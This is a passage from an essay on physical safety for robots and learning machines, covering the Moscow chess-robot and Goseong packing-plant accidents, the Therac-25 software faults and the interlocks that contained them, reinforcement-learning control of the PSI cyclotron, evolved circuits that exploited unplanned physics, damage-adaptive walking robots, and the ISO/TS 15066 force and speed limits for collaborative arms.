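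The organisers blamed both the robot's operators and the boy. Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said that the federation had rented the robot and that its operators had apparently overlooked some flaws (Angelova and McCluskey, *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament*, 2022). In a longer version of his statement, he added that the boy had hurried and that the federation had nothing to do with the robot (Tech Newsday, *Chess Robot Breaks Seven-year-old Boy's Finger In Russia*, 2022). Sergey Smagin, vice-president of the Russian Chess Federation, said that the child had apparently broken the safety rules by not waiting, and called the robot "absolutely safe" (Silicon UK, *Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Boy's Finger*).

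The accident seems to have been the robot's first in more than a decade, but there had been a warning. In 2010 the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik played the same robot, and when it paused he held out his hand to offer a draw. The robot played on. Kramnik, an adult, got his hand out in time, but McGourty writes that he had to pull it away very fast. The incident showed, twelve years before the robot hurt anyone, that the arm would keep moving with a hand in its way.

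Johnson and Verdicchio had written that a chess robot could do more than make moves on a chessboard only if it had sensors and actuators that "detect and operate on embodied human behaviour". The Moscow robot needed no such equipment to break a finger while making a move. A robot would have to find a particular person before it could stab her on purpose, but it can hurt anyone in its way if it is strong and keeps moving. A sensor that detected hands would have made the Moscow robot safer.

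The most direct physical measure that could have helped is a weaker gripper, because chess takes very little force. A heavy piece of 100 grams weighs about 1 newton. If the friction coefficient is 0.5, each of the gripper's two fingers has to press on the piece with about 1 newton to lift it. Five times that would leave a comfortable margin and is still only about the weight of a half-litre bottle of water, too little to break a finger. A spring or a slipping clutch could enforce the limit whatever the software commanded. Fox 9's *Russian chess robot breaks child's finger during Moscow match* (2022) reports that the arm made no severe twisting movement after it grabbed the finger, which suggests that squeezing did the damage. If the arm also pressed the finger against the board, the arm's force would have needed a limit too.

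Another possibility is an interlock, a device that physically prevents a dangerous state whatever the software commands. Light beams around the board could cut power to the motors whenever a hand crossed them. The gripper would also have to spring open when the power went off, since a closed gripper would otherwise keep hold of the finger. The actual precaution was a rule that players should wait, which a seven-year-old had to remember in the middle of a game.

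### The box-handling robot in Goseong

On 7 November 2023 an industrial robot that stacked boxes of peppers on pallets killed a man at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. The man, who was in his forties, worked for a company that installs such robots and was checking the machine's sensor at about 7.45 in the evening, according to Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. The robot grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of injuries to his head and chest.

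Dawn's early report, *Industrial robot kills one in South Korea*, citing the Yonhap news agency, said that the robot appeared to have malfunctioned and mistaken the man for a box. The police soon gave a different account. In The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023), an anonymous official says that this was clearly not a case of a robot confusing a person with a box. Security video indicated that the man had approached carrying a box, which probably triggered the robot. Kang Jin-gi, who led the local police investigations department, said the robot simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets, with no advanced AI. The police were still looking into possible defects, but the early evidence suggested human error.

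The later account is more troubling for anyone who trusts simple machines. If the robot had mistaken the man for a box, a better sensor might have saved him, and the accident could be blamed on an error. If the police were right, the sensor correctly detected a box, and the robot went to pick it up. As in the Roomba argument, the choice of sensor limited what the robot could respond to. This one was for boxes, so the man's presence could not influence the robot at all. Giving a machine fewer senses limits what can make it stop as well as what can set it off.

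Accidents like this have happened many times. Asia Business Daily reports that industrial robots hurt or killed 355 people in South Korea from 2011 to 2020, including 29 who died. The machine caught or pinched the victim in 187 cases and collided with them in another 121. Together these make up 87% of the total, and they come from closing a gripper and swinging an arm, which such robots do in their ordinary work.

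The Moscow arm and the Goseong robot were each built for one narrow task. Each did only what its designers had equipped it to do, and neither accident involved a newly learned skill or a wish to stay switched on. To that extent the accidents support Johnson and Verdicchio. People supplied the grippers, the motors and the commands, and could have supplied weaker ones. But the accidents also show that confining a machine to its task doesn't make it harmless, since the task of picking something up injured the boy and killed the worker. An inspector would have learned more about the danger by measuring how hard each gripper closed than by searching for a weapon.

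## Two radiotherapy machines with the same software fault

A weaker gripper or a light beam that cut the power would have protected the boy in Moscow whatever the robot's software did. The nearest thing to a natural experiment on this kind of protection comes from two radiotherapy machines that hospitals used in the 1980s, the Therac-20 and the Therac-25. Their software contained the same fault. Hardware on the Therac-20 stopped the fault from hurting anyone, but the Therac-25 lacked that hardware, and patients died.

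Neither machine learned its behavior. People wrote every instruction, and the fault was an ordinary programming mistake. The comparison is still relevant to learning machines because the mistake produced a command that nobody had foreseen, and people fear the same from a learned controller. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits, depositions and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

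### Electrons, X-rays and the turntable

Both machines accelerate electrons to destroy tumours. The electron beam can treat shallow tissue directly. To reach deeper tissue, the machine fires the electrons at a target, which gives off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evens out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbs so much radiation that X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the electron current used in electron treatment.

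The Therac-25 kept the equipment for each kind of treatment on a turntable. One position put the target and filter in the beam's path. Another put magnets there to spread the electrons over a safe area. A third, in which the machine was never supposed to fire, held a mirror and a lamp that showed the operator where the beam would land. If the machine fired at X-ray current with no target or filter in the way, a narrow, extremely strong electron beam would hit the patient.

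Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and the French company CGR built the Therac-20 by adding a computer to an older accelerator that could run without one. They kept the older machine's interlocks, along with independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam. AECL then designed the Therac-25 around the computer and moved many of these checks into software. The programs for both machines grew out of the program for an earlier model, the Therac-6, and the Therac-25 also reused routines from the Therac-20.

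### How a quick correction caused an overdose

Most treatments used X-rays, so operators often typed "x" when they wanted "e" for electrons. An operator who noticed the mistake moved the cursor up, changed the letter, and pressed return until the cursor was back at the bottom of the screen.

When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, the program treated the operator's entry as complete. It looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for corrections throughout, but it set the magnets one after another, and a programming error stopped the checks after the first. If the operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom within the eight seconds, that part of the program did not detect the change.

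The separate part of the program that positioned the turntable did read the corrected letter, and it moved the turntable to the electron position. The beam was now set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons, and the software had no check that compared the two. The screen showed the corrected prescription and the words "beam ready".

New operators typed too slowly to trigger the fault, but the operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler had become fast with practice. On 21 March 1986 she made the correction, started the beam, and saw the machine stop with the message "Malfunction 54". The display showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units she had requested, because the strong beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. She was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to continue. The patient, already hurt by the first burst, was getting up from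 the table when the second one hit him. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken.

### The six accidents

Doctors at the time measured radiation in rads. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it. The Therac-25 overdoses hit much smaller areas of the body. Leveson and Turner collected dose estimates for five of the six accidents. In the table, "typical" marks the usual single dose where the patient's own prescription is missing.

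| Place and date | Intended dose (rads) | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | about 200 (typical) | one or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | about 200 (typical) | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | about 200 (typical) | no figure; well below the 1987 dose | Skin ulcer and surgery; survived |
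| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 180 | 16,500–25,000 | Died five months later |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | about 200 (typical) | about 25,000 in AECL's later test | Died three weeks later |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 86 | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April 1987 |

The exact doses are uncertain because clinics that reproduced the fault measured very different amounts. Even the low estimate for the first Tyler patient is about 90 times his prescribed dose.

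The quick correction caused only the two Tyler accidents. The 1987 accident at Yakima came from a fault in a counter. The program repeatedly added one to the counter during set-up, and checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment, and the machine fired with the mirror still in the beam's path. The causes of the other three accidents remain unknown, though an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspected that the Hamilton accident had the same cause as the one at Yakima.

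AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and gave the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion. After the Hamilton accident, a consultant recommended a device, independent of the computer, to check the turntable's position. The Canadian regulator asked for one in November 1985, but AECL did not install it then, and four more accidents followed.

### Blown fuses in Chicago

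After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago's radiotherapy centre, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same fault. At first he couldn't reproduce it. But the centre used the machine to teach students, and according to Leveson and Turner, he had noticed that whenever a new class started, fuses and circuit breakers shut it down, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble disappeared for months. New students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger tried their editing sequences, found some that coincided with blown fuses, and traced these to the fault that had killed the patients in Tyler.

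On the Therac-20, the fault was only a nuisance because the independent circuits kept the beam from turning on when the software sent the wrong settings.

The machines differed in other ways too, so comparing their accident rates would prove little. The evidence from Chicago is better because people traced one fault in two machines and saw what it did in each. Nobody established how much radiation a Therac-20 without its protective circuits would have delivered.

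The interlocks also hid the fault. The Chicago machine had been blowing fuses ever since the centre acquired it, and the cause was found only because patients had died elsewhere. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the two machines shared routines. Anyone who judged the shared code by the Therac-20's record would have attributed to the software the safety that the circuits provided. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its software, so code that has run for years without harm may be dangerous in a new machine.

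### Why an interlock would also limit a learned controller

In the notation x′ = f(x, u, e), correcting a program changes the command u that it sends in some situation, while an interlock changes f, the physical result of the command. The interlock therefore removes states from the reachable set for every policy, whether the policy came from a programmer, from training or from a student's typing errors. *Johnson and Verdicchio* rely on a machine lacking certain parts. An interlock gives the same kind of assurance about a machine that needs its dangerous parts. *From bits to atoms* likewise concludes that robots run by learned models still need mechanical interlocks.

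The FDA came to rely on this reasoning in 1987. One of its directors wrote that the agency could not find every way the Therac-25's software might fail, and doubted that the known faults were the only ones. AECL's final repairs included a hardware interlock on the turntable and a circuit that stopped the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. Leveson and Turner report that the FDA's Ed Miller still could not say that every software problem was gone, but was confident that the added safety features would prevent a catastrophe.

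This assurance holds only if the software cannot switch the interlock off. Leveson's thirty-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain in use. Designers of particle accelerators try to avoid this. At the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland, if a magnet current is outside its set limits, a system that protects the accelerator and its beamlines stops the beam or prevents it from starting, according to *Therapy Control and Patient Safety for Proton Therapy* (2018). The system has its own connection to the devices that shut off the beam. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, the device that dumps the beam must fire if someone unplugs the cable connecting it to the interlock, according to *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines* (2016). Operators there can disable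 some interlocks, but only while the beam is weak.

### What an interlock needs

An interlock can do this only if its designers know the dangerous state beforehand and can physically block it without blocking the machine's work.

It is easier to identify a dangerous state than everything that might cause it. AECL's single-pulse circuit would stop a huge dose whether it came from the quick correction, the counter or a fault that nobody found. But designers have to choose the right thing to measure. A sensor that only reported the turntable's position might not have prevented the Tyler accidents, since the turntable was where the corrected prescription required it to be. Designers can also underestimate the danger. In September 2008 an electrical fault at the LHC released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) reports that the flow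 was much larger than the worst case in an earlier risk analysis. Designers also have to think of a danger before they can guard against it, and they would fit an exhaust interlock to Calo's hybrid car only if they had thought of a closed garage.

A safeguard has to block a dangerous state before it causes harm. The Therac-25's software shut off the beam when it detected too much radiation, but only after three high readings in a row. That took 0.3 seconds, and by then the patient had received the overdose. Cutting the power stops a radiation beam, but it can make other machines dangerous, such as a two-legged robot that needs power to stay upright.

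The Therac-20's interlock prevented almost no useful work, because no treatment calls for an X-ray-strength current without a target in its path. Other machines do useful work in nearly the same state in which they cause harm. A limit on a robot arm's contact force, for example, also limits what the arm can lift.

Surgery is a harder case still. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that removes tumours from hydrogel models of human kidneys. A trained network locates the tumour using a depth camera, and a conventional program plans the cuts for a person to approve. The robot removed eight tumours in a row with 77 cuts, none of which went into a tumour. As one layer of protection, an assistant can block all outside commands to the arms and can stop any cut, whatever the software commands, by pulling the cutting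 tool's power cable. But a cut into the tumour uses the same tool and electricity as a cut beside it, so no simple circuit could block one and allow the other. Surgeons often learn of such a mistake only when the laboratory examines the tissue afterwards, so the assistant may not know to pull the cable in time.

### A learning program at the controls of a proton accelerator

Interlocks are better suited to an accelerator, and PSI has let a learning program run one. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues, 2025) describes a 12-day trial in spring 2025 on a cyclotron, an accelerator in which protons spiral outwards. The program controlled the currents in 13 magnet coils and the voltage of one accelerating cavity. It learned by trial and error from a score, losing points when protons strayed from the beam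 and many more when it tripped an interlock.

PSI's standard protection systems stayed in place, and the team added a software layer on top of them. If beam losses were high or the current was unstable, this layer restored the last good settings. If that failed, it took control away from the program. The team also trained the program with a beam of 20 microamperes, a hundredth of the current that operators used to set up the machine, so that mistakes would do little damage.

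The program tripped interlocks 88 times while training in five configurations of the machine (21, 12, 51, 0 and 4 times). Only seven of these trips came after it had settled on a reliable way of tuning the beam, and it caused none in three overnight runs. Operators who moved the machine between the same configurations by hand tripped interlocks 13 times in much less time. The counts seem to come from the added software layer, so they don't show how often the standard protection would have had to act alone.

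Trips were likely in any case, because a program that learns by trial and error has to try settings whose results it doesn't know. The team prepared some versions on a model of the cyclotron built from past records. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) warns that an action that such a model predicts is safe may still break limits on the real machine. The prepared version learned more slowly and erratically than one without this preparation when only two of the four accelerating cavities were running.

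The team later raised the current in steps to 800 microamperes without further training, and the program restored the beam each time without tripping an interlock. The conventional routine that scrambled the settings between tests caused some trips at these higher currents, before the program had acted.

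## An evolved circuit and an injured walking robot

The learning program at PSI could change 14 settings on the cyclotron, and its designers knew what each one did. Two older experiments gave an automatic search much more freedom over a piece of electronics, and both times the search used physical effects that the experimenters had not planned on. One of the resulting circuits picked up radio signals although nobody had given it a receiver, which is a problem for Johnson and Verdicchio's premise that designers choose a machine's sensors.

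### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex wanted a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, but he did not want to design it. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he did this on a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of cells that software can connect in different ways. Each cell can perform any simple logical operation on two inputs and can exchange signals with its four neighbours. He used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, and 1,800 bits specified what these cells did and how they were connected. That allows 2¹⁸⁰⁰ different settings, a number with 542 digits.

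The circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell passes a signal on in less than 5 billionths of a second, but one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, so the cells had no obvious way to time either tone. Many people thought the task impossible.

The search used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. For each string, a computer configured the real chip with those bits, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and measured the average output voltage during each burst. The string's score, called its fitness, was the difference between the average outputs for the two tones, regardless of how the circuit worked inside. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The algorithm made the other 49 by combining strings, choosing higher-scoring ones more often,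 and then randomly flipping two or three bits in each result.

The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input to its output. By generation 2,800, its output distinguished the tones except for some rapid glitches, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson ran the search for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks and tested about 250,000 circuits on the chip.

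He then held the outputs of individual cells constant to see which cells mattered. The circuit needed only 32 of the 100. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held their outputs constant, and much worse in one case. He suggests that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The chip's makers had meant its transistors to switch between on and off, but the evolved circuit also used the voltages in between.

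Johnson and Verdicchio thought we could rule out some behaviour by reading a machine's program. An inspector with the full wiring diagram of this circuit would have wrongly concluded that it didn't need the unconnected cells.

The circuit was also fragile. It had evolved at temperatures between about 26°C and 36°C. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output was no longer steady. When he moved the final population of circuits to a different part of the same chip, the circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score. Another circuit was nearly perfect there, and 100 more generations restored full performance.

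### The oscillator that became a radio

Paul Layzell, an engineer, later tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, explain that engineers usually set this rate with a capacitor, which is hard to fit on a chip if the rate is low. Layzell wanted to do without one. He built a board on which electronic switches can connect components in any combination, plugged in ten transistors, and let a genetic algorithm set the switches. The target was 25,000 cycles per second, and the score was

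fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and k is a constant. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency measurements taken over two thousandths of a second. The first part of the formula rewarded any strong output, even noise. Layzell had included it because randomly connected transistors hardly ever oscillate, so a score for oscillation alone had given the search nothing to improve on. The second part is largest when the output is steady and on target. It counted only above 60 cycles per second, so that mains hum would not raise the score.

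Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but on an oscilloscope their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They had apparently amplified radio waves from computers in the laboratory, which were steady enough over two thousandths of a second to earn a good score. The circuits used the copper tracks printed on the board, connected to an open switch, as an aerial. Many of the circuits that didn't oscillate reacted to people. Their output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near and stayed high while the person remained there, but it fell if the person was electrically grounded.

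Other circuits depended on the laboratory in ways that would have misled anyone testing them. In some earlier experiments, circuits worked only while the oscilloscope Layzell used to examine them was plugged in, because current flowed to earth through it. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors in one oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%. A computer simulation that included all the stray capacitance Bird and Layzell expected did not oscillate.

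### Whether the circuit gained a sensor

Bird and Layzell argue that the radio circuit constructed a new sensor, because the device, not the experimenter, determined which disturbances in its surroundings were useful. In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, Bird, Layzell and colleagues use a classification by the theorist Peter Cariani to explain how this differs from ordinary learning. Their example is the Khepera, a small research robot with eight infrared sensors, eight light sensors and two wheels with 81 speed settings each. When it learns, it connects these readings and speeds in new ways, much as a writer forms new words from a fixed alphabet, whereas they say the radio circuit added a letter to the alphabet.

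They knew of only one earlier device that had done this. In 1958 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask put electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, in which threads of iron grew where current flowed and dissolved where it didn't. He supplied more current when the threads did what he wanted. In about half a day the threads could distinguish a tone of 50 cycles per second from one of 100, although he had never put in a microphone.

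The reachable set of Layzell's board did not change. The copper tracks could always pick up radio waves, and the switches could always connect them to a transistor. The hardware still limited what the circuits could do. But Johnson and Verdicchio's premise about sensors fails here, because a list of the sensors Layzell had installed would not have included the one the circuit used. He chose the copper tracks to carry current between components, but that did not determine what else they would respond to.

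This is much less likely to happen in an ordinary robot. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, argue that a robot's design rigidly constrains what it can perceive and how it can act. They quote Pask's remark that an electronic valve that also responds to temperature or vibration is "to this extent a bad valve". Engineers take care to make parts respond only to what they are for, and a robot's learning normally changes numbers in a digital memory and cannot rewire the circuit board. So a vacuum cleaner that learns will not turn its circuit board into a radio. Some researchers want to give machines more of this freedom. Braccini (2024), in *Metasensor*, proposes a component that would let a robot's sensors evolve, even while the robot is working.

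A learning robot can use an ordinary sensor for something its designers didn't have in mind. A wheel motor draws more current on thick carpet than on tiles, so a robot that measures this current to protect the motor can also detect carpet. A learned policy could come to depend on this without anyone having decided that it should. The designer's list of sensors is correct, but an inspector who relies on it could miss some of what can influence the robot.

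### Thirteen thousand ways to walk

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, worked with a six-legged robot whose hardware they changed only by damaging it. The robot had 18 motors and a depth camera for estimating its own walking speed. Robots usually cope with damage by diagnosing the fault and then following a plan that engineers have written for it, which fails if nobody foresaw the fault. Cully and colleagues wanted a robot that could find a new way of walking without knowing what was wrong with it.

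In their robot, 36 numbers define a gait, six for each leg, specifying how far, when and for how long the joints move. Each number can take 21 values, which makes about 4 × 10⁴⁷ possible gaits, far too many to try. The researchers therefore sorted gaits by the share of time each foot spent on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. With six feet, this gives 5⁶, or 15,625, kinds of gait.

Before the robot walked, an algorithm called MAP-Elites looked for the fastest gait of each kind in a simulation of the undamaged robot. It first tried 400 random gaits. It then repeatedly picked a stored gait, changed a few of its numbers at random and simulated the result for five seconds. If the new gait was faster than the stored gait of the same kind, or if there was none of that kind yet, the algorithm stored it. It did this 40 million times, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer. The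 resulting map contained about 13,000 gaits, one for roughly five in every six kinds.

When the real robot slows down by more than a set amount, a second algorithm begins to test gaits from the map. It predicts the speed of each one as

predicted speed = speed in the simulation + correction from the trials so far

and chooses the gait for which the predicted speed, plus a small bonus for uncertainty, is highest. The robot walks with this gait for five seconds and measures how far it got. If it did badly, the algorithm lowers its predictions for that gait and for others that use the legs in a similar way, so one failure can rule out a whole family of gaits. It stops when the robot has walked at least 90% as fast as the best prediction left in the map.

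Cully and colleagues tested the robot in six conditions, with 40 runs in each. They compared the gaits it found with a standard hand-designed gait, in which three legs support the robot while the other three swing forward.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found, median (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
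| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

With the four kinds of damage, the robot typically needed 66 seconds and eight trials to find a new gait, though one run in twenty took longer than 134 seconds. The undamaged robot took 24 seconds to find a gait that beat the standard one by about a third. The search, rather than a human designer, produced the new gaits for both the damaged and undamaged robot.

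The algorithm has only the robot's speed, so it has no information about whether a leg is missing or which one. In the notation x′ = f(x, u, e), the damage changes f, and the robot tries different commands u until one works with the new f. An observer could predict that the robot would soon be walking again, but could hardly say how. The researchers also made eight separate maps, which differed because the search is random. Two identical robots with the same broken leg could therefore limp differently.

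An owner who had seen only the standard gait would know little about how the robot might move, like the owner of the galloping robot dog that the philosopher Andreas Matthias imagined. But the robot's motors still limited its best median speed to 0.32 m/s, about a quarter of a person's walking pace, and a person could safely outrun it in any of the 13,000 gaits.

Robot learning usually required someone to return the robot to its starting point after every trial. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret removed this requirement in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016). Their damaged robots learned while carrying on with their task among obstacles and, without human help, recovered most of their ability to move. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) again uses evolutionary search to give damaged robots a new gait.

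### Walking without feet

In one of the 15,625 kinds of gait, no foot ever touches the ground. The team assumed that this place in the map would stay empty, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such stories from researchers. The search filled it, and when the team watched the video, they saw the simulated robot flip onto its back and walk on its elbows with its feet in the air.

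This happened in simulation, so it calls for some caution. The same collection describes simulated creatures that swam at impossible speeds by twitching small parts of their bodies. The simulator calculated motion in simple steps, and the errors that built up during fast movements gave the creatures free energy. Walking on elbows doesn't seem to need such an error, since an elbow can push against the ground much as a foot does. Simulators can also wrongly rule out things that work, as Layzell's did when it predicted that his oscillators would not work.

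*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes a robot arm whose gripper researchers had disabled so that it could not open or close. They expected the arm could only push a small box clumsily around a table. MAP-Elites found a fast sweeping movement that struck the box and forced the fingers apart, leaving the box firmly in their grip. The arm could then carry it to many places.

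This matters for the interlocks that protected the Therac-20's patients. Disabling the gripper's motor removed a command from the arm's action space, but the arm could still use its other motors to reach a state in which the gripper held a box. An engineer who wants to be sure that a robot never picks something up has to make holding it impossible, for example by removing the fingers.

### How far the body narrows learning

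A robot's body strongly influences what it learns, although these cases could suggest that robots can learn almost anything their motors permit. Roy and colleagues write that a robot's physical form can give it an inductive bias, a tendency to learn some things more readily than others. A good bias makes learning much faster and usually makes the robot more specialised. They also point out that many robots have succeeded because people restricted their tasks and surroundings, leaving little to learn.

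The walking experiment supports this. Cully and colleagues also ran a standard learning method directly on the 36 numbers, without the map, and it did not find working gaits. Most of the 4 × 10⁴⁷ combinations presumably move the legs without getting the robot anywhere.

Learning on real machines has tended to stay close to what people demonstrated. *A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics* (Fabisch, Petzoldt and colleagues, 2019) describes an arm that learned to flip a pancake after a person had guided it through the movement. It needed 50 attempts before its first catch. The arm also learned to give way slightly as the pancake landed, which made the pancake less likely to bounce out of the pan. The designers had not planned this movement or directly rewarded it, but it was a small improvement on the task they had set. In another project, training a network to pick up objects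 took more than 1.7 million grasps, by as many as 14 robots at once.

But a bias only makes some behaviour less likely, whereas a missing part can rule it out. The six-legged robot was unlikely to learn to walk on its elbows only because very few combinations of the 36 numbers produce that gait, and 40 million simulated attempts were enough to find one. As computers improve, they can run more simulated attempts, so a manufacturer who relies on a behaviour being hard to learn has weaker protection each year. Relying on a missing part avoids this problem, though somebody could later add the part.

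The map that let the robot adapt could also have limited it. The algorithm can only choose gaits from the map, so a manufacturer that didn't want its robot walking upside down could delete that gait before selling the robot. It could also check all 13,000 gaits one by one in simulation, which nobody could do with 4 × 10⁴⁷. Cully and colleagues ran into the map's limits when they tested their method on an eight-jointed arm with 14 kinds of damage. With 12 of them, the arm always reached its target. With the other two, it succeeded in only 60% and 80% of runs, because the movements that would have worked were not in the map.

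Such a check would cover only the undamaged robot. With a leg missing, the same commands produce different movements, and the researchers had to allow for trials in which the damaged robot fell over. To know what the robot might do after an accident, a manufacturer would have to check the 13,000 gaits again for every kind of damage it could foresee, but the method is meant to handle unforeseen damage.

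## A force-limited robot arm, with and without a knife

Nobody could check every movement the damaged six-legged robot might make. An alternative is to build a robot so light and weak that none of its movements does much harm. Makers of collaborative robots, arms that work beside people without a fence, have tried hardest to do this. One of the best-documented examples is the Lightweight Robot III, an arm from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) that the robot maker KUKA later turned into a product.

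### What makes a robot arm gentle

The DLR arm weighs 13.5 kg and can lift up to 15 kg, according to *Safe Acting and Manipulation in Human Environments* by Haddadin, Parusel and colleagues. Its low weight comes partly from carbon-fibre links, so no command can change it. The same is true of rounded edges and soft padding, which spread the force of a collision over more skin.

A robot arm's compliance, its tendency to give way when something pushes back, can come from its hardware or its software. Engineers can build springs and dampers into the joints. The DLR arm's joints are slightly elastic, but it also relies on impedance control, which drives the motors as if a spring and a damper connected the arm's tip to its target position. The programmer chooses the stiffness of this imaginary spring and can set it very high.

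Torque limits, which cap how hard each joint can turn, also lie partly in the body and partly in software. The motors set an upper limit, but an arm that can lift 15 kg is strong enough to injure someone, so software enforces a lower limit to protect people. Sensors in the joints measure the torque, and a program estimates how much of it comes from outside the arm. If that amount is too high, the program treats it as a collision and stops the arm or lets it go slack. Bélanger-Barrette (2015), in *Are You Still Doubting Collaborative Robot Safety?*, a blog post from the gripper maker Robotiq, notes that without such detection a collaborative arm carries on to its target just as an ordinary industrial robot would.

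### How fast the arm may move

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published rules for such arms in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066. One of the four ways of working it allows, power and force limiting, lets a moving arm touch a person as long as the force and pressure stay below a limit for each part of the body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the limits partly to a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find where pain began. The limits therefore concern pain rather than injury, and the study included no children, who would also be near a robot at home.

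In 2025 a new edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots, adopted these limits unchanged. It also now calls only an application collaborative, meaning the arm together with its tool and task, and no longer a robot by itself. Zanella and colleagues explain that people had come to believe these arms were safe by design and took too few precautions.

A limit on force is hard to apply directly, because the force depends on what the arm hits. Engineers therefore convert it into a limit on speed. Picture the arm as a mass m₁ moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m₂ at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k. The arm slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed v*, and at that moment the spring is as compressed as it will get. Momentum stays the same, so

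m₁ v = (m₁ + m₂) v*

The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the arm had before. The difference is ½ m v², where m is the reduced mass of the pair:

1/m = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂

The missing energy is in the spring. A spring that pushes back with force F holds the energy F²/2k, so ½ m v² = F²/2k, and the greatest permitted speed is

v = F / √(k m)

where F is the permitted force. ISO/TS 15066 reaches the same formula by assuming that the collision is completely inelastic, with no bounce. Zanella and colleagues show that the assumption is unnecessary, since the force peaks before any bounce begins.

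Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the published values for 12 parts of the body. For a hand, the permitted force is 140 newtons, the stiffness 75 newtons per millimetre and the mass 0.6 kg. The chest has the same permitted force, but it is softer, at 25 newtons per millimetre, and counts as 40 kg. For the arm, the rule takes half the mass of its moving parts plus whatever it carries. If all 13.5 kg of the DLR arm counts as moving, that makes 6.75 kg for the empty arm. The reduced mass is then 0.55 kg for the hand and 5.8 kg for the chest, and the speed limits are

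hand: 140 / √(75,000 × 0.55) ≈ 0.69 m/s

chest: 140 / √(25,000 × 5.8) ≈ 0.37 m/s

The hand has the higher limit, although it is stiffer, because it is light enough for the arm to knock aside. A hand lying on a table under the arm can't move aside. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 has no separate formula for this case, and they recommend treating the body part as infinitely heavy, which makes m the mass of the arm. The next table compares the DLR arm with a 235 kg industrial robot, counting half of each machine's weight.

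| What the robot hits | Limit for the 13.5 kg arm | Limit for the 235 kg robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 0.69 m/s | 0.66 m/s |
| Hand, trapped against a table | 0.20 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| Chest, free to move | 0.37 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| Chest, trapped against a wall | 0.34 m/s | 0.08 m/s |

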